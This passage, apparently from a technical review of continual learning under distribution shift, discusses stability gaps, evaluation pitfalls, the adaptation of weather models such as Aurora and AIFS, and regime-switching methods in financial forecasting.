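Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that neither objective is best in every environment, and that trying to do well on all past tasks amounts to assuming the future will resemble the past. Their argument is about a single model trained on mixed data, not a pool of separate experts.

### The stability gap

Tests at the end of each task can miss a severe drop in accuracy between tests. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply just after a switch to a new task and then partly recovered. They call this the stability gap.

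Replay caused a small stability gap in the two-weight example because it starts to pull the weights back only after they have moved. EWC and distillation have the same weakness, because the gradient of their penalties is zero until the weights change (for EWC) or the outputs change (for distillation). De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with all of these methods and also with gradient projection, which their explanation accounts for less well.

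To measure the collapse, they record the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the network learned it. If $m$ is the average of these minima and $a$ is the accuracy on the current task, worst-case accuracy after $k$ tasks is

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac1k\, a + \left(1 - \frac1k\right) m$$

On 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9% but a worst-case accuracy of 4.1%. Nearly all of the 4.1% came from the current task, since $m$ was 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of every update raised $m$ to 3.6%, so infrequent tests missed some of the forgetting. Worst-case accuracy is deliberately pessimistic, because it combines minima that may have occurred at different times.

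A related measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests. It needs no boundaries in the training stream, though the evaluator still has to choose the test sets. On the same photographs, with a test after each update and a window of ten tests, it averaged 56.6 percentage points.

Larger shifts made the gap worse. In a test where each new task rotated handwritten digits further, increasing the rotation per task from 10° to 80° lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points.

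The stability gap can still occur when an agent has unlimited access to old tasks. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained four algorithms to balance a pole in three tasks that presented the same information in different coordinates. The agents kept practising every task they had met, in equal proportions, and were told which task they were doing. All four algorithms still showed a sharp drop on an old task after at least one switch. For two of the algorithms, policies along a straight line between the weights before and after training on a new task all performed well on the first task, so training could have avoided the drop on that task by following this line.

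*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that other researchers have traced much of the temporary loss to the network's final layer. Several remedies act around the time of the switch. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually increases the weight of new-task examples from zero, which substantially reduced the drop. *STABLE* (2026) pulls the network's weights back more strongly after a switch. A remedy that has to wait for an alarm may come too late, because much of the collapse can happen within ten updates.

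How much a stability gap matters depends on the stream. In the electricity example, the gap does no harm if the model recovers before the factory reopens. It is more serious when old and new cases arrive together, or when regimes are so short that an old one returns before the model recovers.

### High accuracy from repeated labels

A classifier can also score well on predict-then-train accuracy without using its input, if labels often repeat. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied a time-ordered stream of landmark photographs in 10,788 classes. A "blind" classifier that only repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time, because people often upload several pictures of the same place in a row. Random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time.

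Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues trained a network with one update per batch and varied only which images it trained on. "Online accuracy" means accuracy on each batch before the network trains on it, and "retention" means final accuracy on test images from the whole stream.

| Training images | Online accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The latest ones | 78% | 7% |
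| A random sample of all past ones | 34% | 42% |

Training only the final layer of a network with stronger pretraining, again on the latest images, raised online accuracy to 82% and lowered retention to 5%.

To fix this, they measure near-future accuracy, which tests the model on images slightly later in the stream. They choose the shortest delay at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 images for this stream. With that delay, the accuracy of the networks trained on the latest images fell by about 70 points, while the accuracy of those trained on random past images hardly changed, so the ranking reversed.

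Recent labels are sometimes a legitimate clue, however. An electricity forecaster has the last hour's demand when it predicts the next hour's, and it should use that information. The fair test is whether it beats a forecast that repeats recent values. Near-future accuracy would also penalize the forecaster for failing to anticipate shifts. With a delay of 256 hours, the evaluator would spend the 256 hours before the factory closed testing a model trained on factory-open demand against factory-closed demand.

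### A benchmark with gradual transitions

*DRIFT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test how much existing methods depend on sharp boundaries between tasks. The learner classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. The benchmark mixes hidden tasks using overlapping bell curves, like the Gaussian schedule described earlier, and can vary the overlap from almost none to nearly complete.

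Sun and colleagues report that, on a citation network with 40 subject areas, the best continual-learning method beat plain training by 43.3 points when switches were abrupt and by 16.4 points when they were gradual. These gains are not directly comparable, because the abrupt stream is scored by final accuracy and the gradual one by average accuracy throughout the stream on all tasks, including those that have not appeared yet. Under the second score, even a learner that mastered every task immediately and never forgot would average only about half of its final accuracy.

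Comparisons with a single score still support the main finding. The best gain in final accuracy on the citation network was 12.3 points when every task supplied 10% of its data throughout the stream, and 5.5 points when every task supplied 30%. On another citation network, the best gain in average accuracy fell from 19.7 to 12.2 points as the overlap grew. Overlap helps plain training because mixed batches already act as a form of replay.

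The task-free method of Aljundi and colleagues, which relies on plateaus and peaks in the loss, struggled most clearly on a network of Reddit posts. With abrupt switches it scored 49.9%, compared with 28.3% for plain training, but with gradual ones it scored 21.6%, compared with 35.3% for plain training. On the first citation network, the text of the paper reports a fall from 55.5% to 23.1%, but its results table seems to give 38.4% for the gradual stream. Either way, a "task-free" method that isn't told where the boundaries are can still depend on their being sharp. DRIFT does not include regimes that return after a long absence, so it can't show which methods retain them.

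### Fair comparisons and knowledge of the future

Differences in computation can affect which method looks best. In near-future tests by Hammoud and colleagues, a replay-trained network with a modified output layer had the highest accuracy on the landmark stream, 38%, when methods could make ten updates per batch. When they could make only one, a nearest-neighbour lookup on frozen pretrained features did best, at 29%. Lanzillotta and colleagues match the number and size of updates across learners, but the learner that keeps all past data uses much more memory.

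Tuning can also give a learner information it would not have in use. De Lange and colleagues chose replay's settings by its final accuracy over all the tasks, which suits their purpose of showing that even well-tuned replay collapses. To estimate how a learner would perform on a new stream, an evaluator should choose the settings on an early part of the stream and keep them fixed for the rest.

Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, argue that many methods make hidden assumptions about future data. They define an "agnostic" learner as one that makes no assumptions about what the next task could be, which is a stricter requirement than "task-agnostic". A pretrained image network does not meet this definition, and neither does a model whose size was chosen to suit the full dataset.

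A simple classifier can show how much pretraining contributes. It averages the pretrained features of each class and assigns every test image to the class with the nearest average. Learning a new class leaves the other averages unchanged, so this classifier cannot forget them. It scored 77.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.0% for DSDM, a continual-learning method that uses the same features. It also scored higher on CORe50, by 65.7% to 57.6%, but lower on CIFAR-100, by 53.5% to 63.3%. On two of the three datasets, the features alone could account for DSDM's performance.

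They also generated images of random noise and labelled them with a simple linear rule. A network trained on the raw pixels could learn the rule, but classifiers that received only the pretrained features could not. This shows that the features had discarded information that a future task might need. It does not make pretraining a bad choice, because few real streams look like noise.

Their alternative, OPRE, compresses the data instead of relying on pretrained features. It divides each image into small patches, rounds the colours, and stores a patch only if no stored patch is very similar. At test time, it trains a new network on the reconstructed images. With the same amount of memory, OPRE scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.9% and 56.6% for storing randomly selected whole images. But it kept 57% of all the patches and retrained from scratch, so it is closer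 to storing a compressed dataset than to updating a model on a stream. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that a fully agnostic learner is impossible in practice, and that OPRE makes its own assumptions, such as which patches count as similar.

For AI agents that store memories between tasks, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing an ability before the agent acquires it, immediately afterward and after later updates. It also recommends running a second copy of the agent that has the same underlying model, tools and computing budget but resets its memory. This copy serves the same purpose as the resetting baseline in the tests of MICE.

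## Weather forecasting: recurring circulation patterns in a changing climate

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the data stream by splitting a dataset or choosing the order of its regimes. Weather data shift naturally, often in several ways at once. These shifts differ in how abrupt they are and whether they recur.

### What changes and what returns

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and alters weather around the world for months. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a fluctuation in the difference in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores, and strongly affects European winters. These patterns recur within a warming trend that does not reverse. Forecasting centres also occasionally replace the systems that produce a model's inputs.

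| Change | How it arrives | Does it return? | Does the input reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | Gradually | Every year | Yes, through the date and sunlight |
| El Niño | Over months | Every few years, irregularly | Mostly, through ocean temperatures and winds |
| North Atlantic Oscillation | Over days or weeks | Often | Yes, through air pressure |
| New analysis system | Overnight | No | Partly |
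| Warming trend | Over decades | No | Partly |

An AI weather model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later. The physics connecting the two states is the same in an El Niño winter as in any other, so one function could be right in both, unlike in the electricity stream. The model can still forget one circulation pattern while training on another, but it may not need a separate expert for each.

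A change to a new analysis system is more like the factory case. An analysis is a forecasting centre's best estimate of the current atmosphere, made by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. When the centre changes that model, the same weather produces different numbers.

### Adapting Aurora to 54 years of weather

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, tested online adaptation on the longest natural data stream in this field, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They trained Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on data from 1959 to 1968. They then ran it in chronological order through the data from 1969 to 2022, forecasting twice a day and updating the model only after the true values had arrived.

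Aurora's own weights stay frozen. The method adds two corrections to its forecast $f(x)$ for each variable:

$$\hat y = f(x) + d(x) + q\,b$$

The first correction, $d(x)$, depends on the current weather. To build it, Xiong and colleagues computed the gradients of the loss on the 1959–1968 data for layers near Aurora's output. They found the 128 input directions and 128 output directions that mattered most in each layer, and stored them as the columns of $V$ and $U$. If $W$ holds a layer's frozen weights and $h$ its input, the adapted layer computes

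$$W h + U K V^\top h$$

Only the small matrix $K$ is trained during the stream. The directions stay fixed, but the size of the correction changes with $h$.

The second correction, $b$, is a map of persistent errors. If Aurora's forecasts are always too cold over Siberia, the map learns to raise the forecast temperature there. Each new error enters a weighted average with a half-life of seven days, so the latest error gets a weight of about 9%. Forecasts that start at midnight and at noon have separate maps.

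The gate $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the map to add. It starts at one half and rises for a variable when adding the full map would have reduced the error. The update uses the same exponential weighting as the expert-switching algorithms. A theorem bounds the gate's regret against always using the map or never using it, but the bound is small only if the gate changes very slowly. At the gate speed used in the experiments, the bound on average regret is one eighth of the largest possible loss.

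The table shows mean squared errors for six-hour forecasts. δ-Adapter was the strongest of six existing online methods. "Error map only" adds only a running bias correction to frozen Aurora.

| Variable | Frozen Aurora | δ-Adapter | Error map only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential about 5.5 km up | 1,410 | 676 | 623 | 582 |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | 0.327 | 0.310 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
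| Sea-level pressure | 1,203 | 1,089 | 1,016 | 977 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m | 0.1406 | 0.1396 | 0.1434 | 0.1385 |

The full method's squared error was 4.17% lower than δ-Adapter's over all 69 variables and lead times from 6 to 72 hours. FSNet, which stores adjustments to a single network, did slightly worse than frozen Aurora on all four wind variables in the six-hour comparison.

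The simplest component, the error map, produced most of the improvement in several variables. On its own, it achieved about 92% of the full method's gain over frozen Aurora for temperature near the ground and 95% for geopotential, and it beat δ-Adapter on both. For wind, however, the map made forecasts worse than no correction, so the gate was useful mainly because it could reduce the map's correction.

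The choice of directions mattered less, as replacing the chosen ones with random ones raised the average squared error by only about 2%. That average is in raw units, so geopotential dominates it.

The adaptation rate mattered far more. Increasing it from 0.002 to 0.005 more than doubled the average squared error. Xiong and colleagues seem to have compared these settings on the same 54 years they used for the final results, which a forecaster starting in 1969 could not have done.

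### Climate departure and forecast error

Xiong and colleagues measured how much the climate had changed by comparing each year's distribution of near-ground temperatures with that of 1959–1968. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Frozen Aurora's squared error for near-ground temperature rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 over the evaluation periods, while the adapted model's stayed near 0.25. In years when the distance was larger, the frozen model's error tended to be larger (correlation 0.84), as did the relative gain from adaptation (correlation 0.79).

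The correlation with frozen-model error was similarly strong for temperature higher in the atmosphere and for geopotential, but only 0.40 to 0.58 for the winds and 0.06 for sea-level pressure. A distance between global distributions does not account for location, and pressure forecasts depend heavily on where storms and highs are.

These correlations do not prove that climate change caused the errors. Any two quantities that rise over 54 years will be correlated. The observations behind ERA5 also changed over that time, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) notes that they are denser and better in recent years. A frozen model trained on the 1960s could therefore do worse on later data partly because those data come from different observations.

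### Circulation patterns and the missing test of retention

Xiong and colleagues also examined the corrections to near-ground temperature separately for one season each of a strong El Niño (1997/98), the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation (2009/10), and two other large-scale circulation patterns. The error map helped in all four seasons. The weather-dependent correction was harmful in several, and the map compensated for this.

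The pattern was reversed for geopotential during two typhoons. The weather-dependent correction contributed gains of 65.7% for Typhoon Haiyan and 30.5% for Typhoon Hagibis, while the map added little or made the forecasts worse. That makes sense, because the map changes too slowly to follow a fast-moving typhoon.

The study measures adaptation, not whether the model remembers an earlier El Niño. It never tests the final model on earlier years or compares performance on a pattern's first occurrence with performance on later ones. The error map could not store much between occurrences, because its half-life is seven days and an error from 90 days ago has about one seven-thousandth of its original weight. Any longer memory must be in $K$, which keeps training with no replay or penalty to protect what it has learned.

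Because the 1968 model's weights are frozen, setting both corrections to zero restores it exactly, so adaptation can lose only what the model has learned since then. If the model had severely forgotten the seasons, the stream error would have risen, because each season returned more than 50 times. A direct test of recall would compare the adapted model with a copy that resets $K$ before each El Niño, and score both over the first few weeks of the event.

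The study also lacks a retraining baseline. Training Aurora on the first ten years took 576 GPU-hours, or three days on the eight-GPU cluster, while adapting it over the next 54 years took only about 57 GPU-hours. Retraining every decade or so would have taken much more compute than online updating, but it was feasible as a comparison. Some of the gain may reflect how little data the frozen model had seen, and a retraining baseline would have helped check this.

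### TwoTierReplay in Beijing

Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, measure retention, but only of one year's data. They forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution and wind speed at 12 monitoring stations in Beijing, 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. They trained a small recurrent network on the year from March 2013, then gave it a three-year stream of data. The stations kept their data private and shared only their model weights, which a server averaged.

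Each station computes the median $m$ of its forecast errors in the first year, and the median absolute distance from $m$, called MAD. It raises an alarm when the error exceeds

$$m + 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

for two forecast windows in a row. One alarm makes all 12 stations update, so that the stations without a shift can help stabilize the shared model.

This is a low threshold. If errors are normally distributed, it is one standard deviation above the median, and a station whose error distribution had not changed would exceed it about 16% of the time. If errors were also independent across windows and stations, at least one of the 12 stations would meet the alarm condition in about a quarter of the windows. Forecast errors are not independent, but the method may still be closer to adapting frequently than to detecting rare shifts. Hallak and Kem do not report how often the method updated.

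The method, TwoTierReplay, keeps two memories. The fixed one holds 10% of the first year's examples, selected by a clustering algorithm to be representative. The other holds the latest 300 examples, or about 12 days of hourly data. Once both contain data, 80% of replayed examples come from the fixed memory.

Hallak and Kem score each method by adding its error on the stream to its forgetting, which is the rise in its error on the first year. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores for six-hour forecasts and the average score over all nine combinations of target and horizon.

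| Method | Temperature | Fine particles | Wind | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.241 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.188 |
| Training on recent data only | 0.214 | 0.161 | 0.177 | 0.189 |
| EWC | 0.204 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| Single-buffer replay | 0.197 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| TwoTierReplay | 0.183 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.156 |

TwoTierReplay had the lowest score in all nine cases, and its average was 11.4% below that of single-buffer replay. But the paper reports only the sum of stream error and forgetting, which can be misleading. Forgetting can be negative if updates improve the model on the first year, so a method could lower its score by training further on first-year examples without forecasting the stream any better. TwoTierReplay replays first-year examples, and the retention test covers that same year.

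The comparison with single-buffer replay is also unclear. The paper describes that buffer in one place as gradually replacing first-year examples with recent ones, and in another as containing representative first-year examples.

Keeping the full first year is sensible because it contains every season, but it has only one example of each. If an unusual pollution pattern first appeared in 2015 and returned in 2016, neither memory would hold it, because it came after the first year and more than 12 days before its return. The score would not penalize forgetting it either. If emissions fell permanently after 2014, protecting forecasts for the old conditions could make current forecasts worse. Treating the first year as all that is worth keeping avoids the harder problem of deciding which later regimes to store.

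### When power forecasts benefit from forgetting

In *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026) show that the right amount of memory can differ between two parts of the same forecaster. They studied 95 power generators, consumers and groups of consumers in a German research project. The forecaster's inputs are weather forecasts and the time of day and year. An autoencoder compresses these inputs and learns to reconstruct them. A second network, the predictor, turns the compressed inputs into a power forecast.

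The models were trained on the first 104 days, updated over the next 570, and tested on the final 31. Each component collected examples with unusually large errors and updated when it had 3,000 or 5,000 of them. In the table, test errors are averages over the 95 series, and "forgetting" is the relative increase in error on the first 104 days, so a value of 2 means the error tripled.

| Method | Reconstruction: test error | Forgetting | Power: test error | Forgetting |
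|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 104 days only | 0.203 | – | 0.165 | – |
| Online EWC | 0.180 | 91.3 | 0.140 | 2.06 |
| EWC with some familiar recent examples | 0.208 | 90.4 | 0.135 | 2.08 |
| Random replay | 0.053 | 0.67 | 0.159 | 1.08 |
| Generative replay | 0.045 | 0.55 | 0.152 | 0.34 |
| Trained on all data before the test | 0.021 | – | 0.142 | – |

Replay was far better for reconstructing the inputs, though EWC's forgetting ratios look enormous partly because the original error was only about 0.005. For forecasting power, the two EWC methods forgot more than replay but had lower test errors, which were also slightly lower than those of a model trained on all the earlier data.

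He, Uhrweiller and Sick suggest that the weather inputs keep returning to familiar patterns while the relationship between weather and power changes. For example, new solar panels would make an old record of sunshine and grid demand misleading. Online EWC may then help because its old importance values decay, which lets the predictor adapt to the new relationship.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because EWC and replay differ in much more than how fast they forget. A direct test would vary only EWC's decay rate. The experiment also tests on a single month, and the stream contained that time of year only once before. Replay might do better in a longer test that included more recurring seasons.

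### How forecasting centres update their models

Operational centres mostly update their AI models in scheduled releases. ECMWF trains its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) first on decades of ERA5 data and then on recent analyses from its daily operations. For the ensemble version released in May 2026, it used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 in the first stage and operational analyses from 2018 to 2024 in the second.

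The second stage is needed because ERA5 and current analyses differ. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model with a resolution of about 31 km, while the current version has a resolution of about 9 km and treats the ocean differently. Such differences can greatly affect forecasts. In *AIFS-COMPO* (2026), forecasts from an air-quality model trained only on reconstructed data had almost no correlation with observed changes in coarse-particle pollution by the second day. Fine-tuning on operational data greatly improved the forecasts.

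ECMWF has also experienced an abrupt change in its data. Its first operational AIFS model initially performed well, but later began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. According to slides from ECMWF (2026), one cause was a change in soil moisture after an update to the physics-based model that supplies the starting conditions.

The next major update, Cycle 50r1, raised the old AIFS model's errors in near-ground temperature by up to 20% in tests, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. This time ECMWF knew about the shift beforehand, had five months of trial data from the new system, and switched both models on the same day, 12 May 2026.

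Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to use the trial data in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. When they added a final training stage on the trial data alone, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new system, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the trial data with older operational analyses worked better. This is a form of replay, and here it helped the model learn the new system as well as retain the old one.

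In the Arctic, errors in near-ground temperature were still up to 30% higher than before when each model was scored against its own analysis. The problem was smaller when the models were scored against observations. The trial data covered mid-May to September and December of 2024, so the model had seen only one month of northern winter under the new system.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) follows a similar approach. NOAA's *Change Log* describes the agency's first operational global AI model, from December 2025, as a fine-tuned version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The National Weather Service (2026) announced an upgrade for 27 July 2026 that included fine-tuning on four years of NOAA's own analyses.

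Fine-tuning on operational data doesn't always help. In *CSU-PCAST* (2025), a model for heavy rain got slightly worse after extra training on US analyses, even with a tiny learning rate. This may be because it learned the errors in those analyses. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) instead keeps the forecasting model frozen and adjusts the starting conditions until they and the resulting forecast agree better with observations.

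When the date of a shift is known, scheduled updates have clear advantages over online ones because the centre can train on old and new data together, test the result and release it before any forecasts get worse. An error map like that of Xiong and colleagues would take three weeks after the switch to remove 87.5% of a constant bias. But it could correct problems that nobody anticipated, such as a new regional bias, long before the next release. The centre could use both approaches, but it would have to reset the map whenever it replaced the model whose errors the map had learned.

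Even full retraining will involve a change of data, because ECMWF is producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the first release, which will cover 2007 onward.

### Extremes with no precedent

Remembering past patterns cannot help a model forecast a heatwave hotter than any in the record. Online learning may not help either, because the heatwave can end before the model has enough data. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about electricity demand during extreme weather, when examples are rare and true values may arrive late.

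Their method, AdaCNP, keeps its weights fixed at forecast time and compares the current conditions with a set of past examples. If $s_i$ is the learned similarity of example $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The model uses the weighted examples to predict a range of possible demand. On real power-system data, it reduced squared error by 22% compared with the strongest alternative.

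That is good evidence for making better use of rare examples, but it does not solve the problem of having none. AdaCNP's weights always add up to 1, however poor the matches are. If the hottest day in the electricity forecaster's record reached 38°C and tomorrow will reach 43°C, AdaCNP would still give all its weight to days of 38°C or less. It can extrapolate because it also receives tomorrow's temperature as an input, but the stored examples do not show whether demand will keep rising or level off once every air conditioner is running.

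The error map in the Aurora study has a different weakness. If a five-day heatwave causes the same forecast error every day, the map will have learned only 39% of that error by the end. It will then apply this correction to normal weather, and half of the correction will remain a week later, even though the heatwave regime may never return. Xiong and colleagues do not score record-breaking events separately, so their averages could hide such errors.

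## Financial forecasting: noisy regimes and imperfect repetition

Financial markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, but these regimes are harder to identify than seasons or an El Niño. Forecasters can't measure a market's regime directly, whereas they can measure the temperature of the Pacific. Daily price movements are mostly noise, and investors react to patterns that other investors find.

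### Hidden states and Hamilton's filter

The Markov-switching model is the standard description of such regimes. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) lets the parameters of a forecasting equation jump between a few values, depending on a state that the forecaster never observes. Hamilton found recurring shifts between growth and decline in US output after the Second World War, and a typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in output.

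The word "Markov" means that the current state depends only on the one before it. As Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, explain, a transition matrix gives the probability $A_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. A filter uses this matrix to update the probability of each state in two steps:

$$\hat p_t(j) = \sum_i p_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad p_t(j) = \frac{\hat p_t(j)\, f_j(y_t)}{\sum_k \hat p_t(k)\, f_k(y_t)}$$

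The first step allows for a change of state since yesterday. The second multiplies the probability of each state $j$ by $f_j(y_t)$, the probability density of today's return $y_t$ in that state, and rescales.

Suppose daily returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 1% in the calm state and 2% in the turbulent one. A calm market stays calm the next day with probability 0.99, and a turbulent one stays turbulent with probability 0.95, so turbulence lasts 20 days on average. Now suppose prices fall by 3% in a day.

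| | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability yesterday | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Prediction for today | 0.896 | 0.104 |
| Density of a 3% fall | 0.0044 | 0.0648 |
| Updated probability | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A second 3% fall would raise the probability of turbulence to 0.96, while a day with no price change would lower it to 0.43.

Unlike Adams and MacKay's method, which starts every new regime from the prior, this model keeps the parameters of each known state and reuses them when turbulence returns. But its probabilities always add up to 1 over those states, so the filter has to assign an unprecedented crisis to one of them.

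### Why the kind of shift matters

A change in volatility is far quicker to detect than a change in average returns. By the law of detection delay, the number of readings needed is roughly the evidence required divided by the evidence per reading. If we require a log-likelihood ratio of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the data must be 100 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one.

Take daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%, and let their mean fall by 0.05 percentage points. That is more than 12 points a year, enough to turn a good year for shares into a loss. The evidence per day is

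$$D_{\text{mean}} = \frac{0.05^2}{2 \times 1^2} = 0.00125$$

so the ratio takes about 3,700 trading days to reach ln 100, or nearly 15 years. If volatility doubles instead and the mean stays the same, the evidence per day is

$$D_{\text{volatility}} = \tfrac12\,(4 - 1 - \ln 4) \approx 0.81$$

and about six days are enough. (The average first crossing comes after eight or nine days, because a single large move often carries the ratio well past the threshold.)

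The calculation assumes normal, independent returns and a forecaster who knows both regimes exactly. Real returns include more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce, so a few isolated jumps can look like a change in volatility. Having to estimate the new regime would slow detection further.

Even perfectly labelled data stored from the old regime would leave its mean return too uncertain to be of much use in forecasting. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three US recessions between 1990 and 2016, which lasted 31 months in all, or about 650 trading days. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, the average daily return over 650 days has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.05-point shift in the mean.

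Volatility has the opposite problem. The records would let us estimate it to within about 3%, but 20 days of new data are enough to estimate it to within 16%, so recall saves only a few weeks. Recall looks most promising for something in between, such as a relationship between many predictors and returns that takes years to learn but recurs with an easily recognized change in volatility.

### Rolling windows as the baseline

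Most forecasters handle changing markets by retraining. A rolling window refits the model at regular intervals on, say, the latest 64 months, while an expanding window uses all the data so far. A rolling window forgets old data by design, so when the recession of 2007 began, a 64-month window contained no data from the 2001 recession. A rolling window of this length also adapts slowly, because six months into a crisis, only 9% of its data come from that crisis.

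Capponi and colleagues tested how much past data to train on when forecasting the returns of 17 US industry portfolios, keeping the data in strict chronological order. During the three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months did better in more than half of the industries than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all past data. A complex model needs a long history to keep its estimates stable, but a long history includes more data from outdated conditions.

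Their method, ATOMS, chooses the model and the training window together each month:

1. It fits linear models and random forests on windows ranging from one month to all available history, and holds back a fifth of the days for validation.
2. It compares two candidates at a time on recent held-back days. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look, balancing noise against outdated data.
3. The winners go on to further comparisons until one candidate remains.

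The table gives $R^2$, the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain, averaged over the industries. A negative value means the forecasts did worse than always forecasting zero. The fixed-window methods select from the same candidates but always validate them on the same amount of recent data.

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
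| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Latest 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Latest 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Two-state Markov switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

No fixed window was best in every recession. The 1990 result is odd because the 32-month window was only one to five months shorter than "all history". The data begin in September 1987, so "all history" was then only 33 to 37 months long. From July 1990, the months the 32-month window left out included the crash of October 1987. Dropping an old crisis from the data may have helped in a new one, but five months of returns could also produce such a difference by chance.

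The Markov-switching model did badly, but it had to estimate a separate response to 129 predictors in each state, starting with under three years of data. Capponi and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its result in 1990, and they also blame the fixed linear rule within each state.

Better forecasts gave a better portfolio, with a monthly Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 0.33 for ATOMS and 0.30 for the best fixed window. But the study assumes very low trading costs. The portfolio traded about 12 times its capital each month, at a cost of roughly 0.002% of capital. If trading cost 0.05% of each amount traded, the monthly cost would be 0.6% of capital. ATOMS traded slightly less than the best fixed window, so it might still do better than that window at higher costs, even if it were no longer profitable.

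Smaller studies report less consistent results from retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) compared trading agents trained once with agents retrained on all past data before each slice of a 2019–2020 test. Retraining raised the annual return of two algorithms, from 20% to 30% and from 28% to 32%, but lowered that of a third algorithm from 56% to 30%. Two years of data from one market are not enough to tell which effect is typical. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) also tests chronologically, on both sides of the sharp change from the falling market of 2022 to the recovery of 2023. The design is sensible but includes only one such change.

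### Regime labels and hindsight

Regime labels can leak future information into a study even when the returns are kept in time order. Hamilton's filter estimates each day's regime probabilities using only data up to that day, while a smoother revises them using later data. In the example above, the filter puts the probability of turbulence at 0.63 on the day of the 3% fall. If prices fall by 3% again the next day, the smoothed probability for the first day rises to 0.95. If they don't move, it drops to 0.47, and the first day's label changes from turbulent to calm. A model that receives the smoothed label as an input is therefore given information about the next day's return.

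This affects the main benchmark for continual learning on market data. In *Real World Time Series Benchmark Datasets with Distribution Shifts*, Pasula (2023) assembled about 30 years of prices for West Texas Intermediate, Brent and Dubai crude oil. Pasula used percentage price changes as a proxy for volatility, weekly for the first two and monthly for Dubai. Pasula then fitted a Markov-switching model to each series, chose three regimes using standard measures that penalize extra parameters, and labeled each date with the regime that had the highest smoothed probability.

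Four continual learners then forecast each series with and without the labels as an extra input. One selected among expert models, and another blended them. The other two were versions of MAML, which learns a good starting point for adaptation. One of these adapted to a block of recent readings (13 weeks, or three months for Dubai), and the other adapted to each new reading. The labels reduced squared error in all 36 combinations of learner, series and forecasting horizon, with ten runs of each.

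This consistency shows that the labels contain useful information, but some of it comes from after the forecast date. A learner working in real time would have only the filtered probabilities from a model fitted to past data, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain. The labels also depended on Pasula's judgement that regimes based on daily prices switched unrealistically often and that weekly prices gave more reasonable ones.

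*Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) distinguishes regime analysis, which sorts past periods into similar groups, from a timing strategy, which must link what investors knew at the end of each period to later returns. A method that groups past periods well may still fail to predict later returns.

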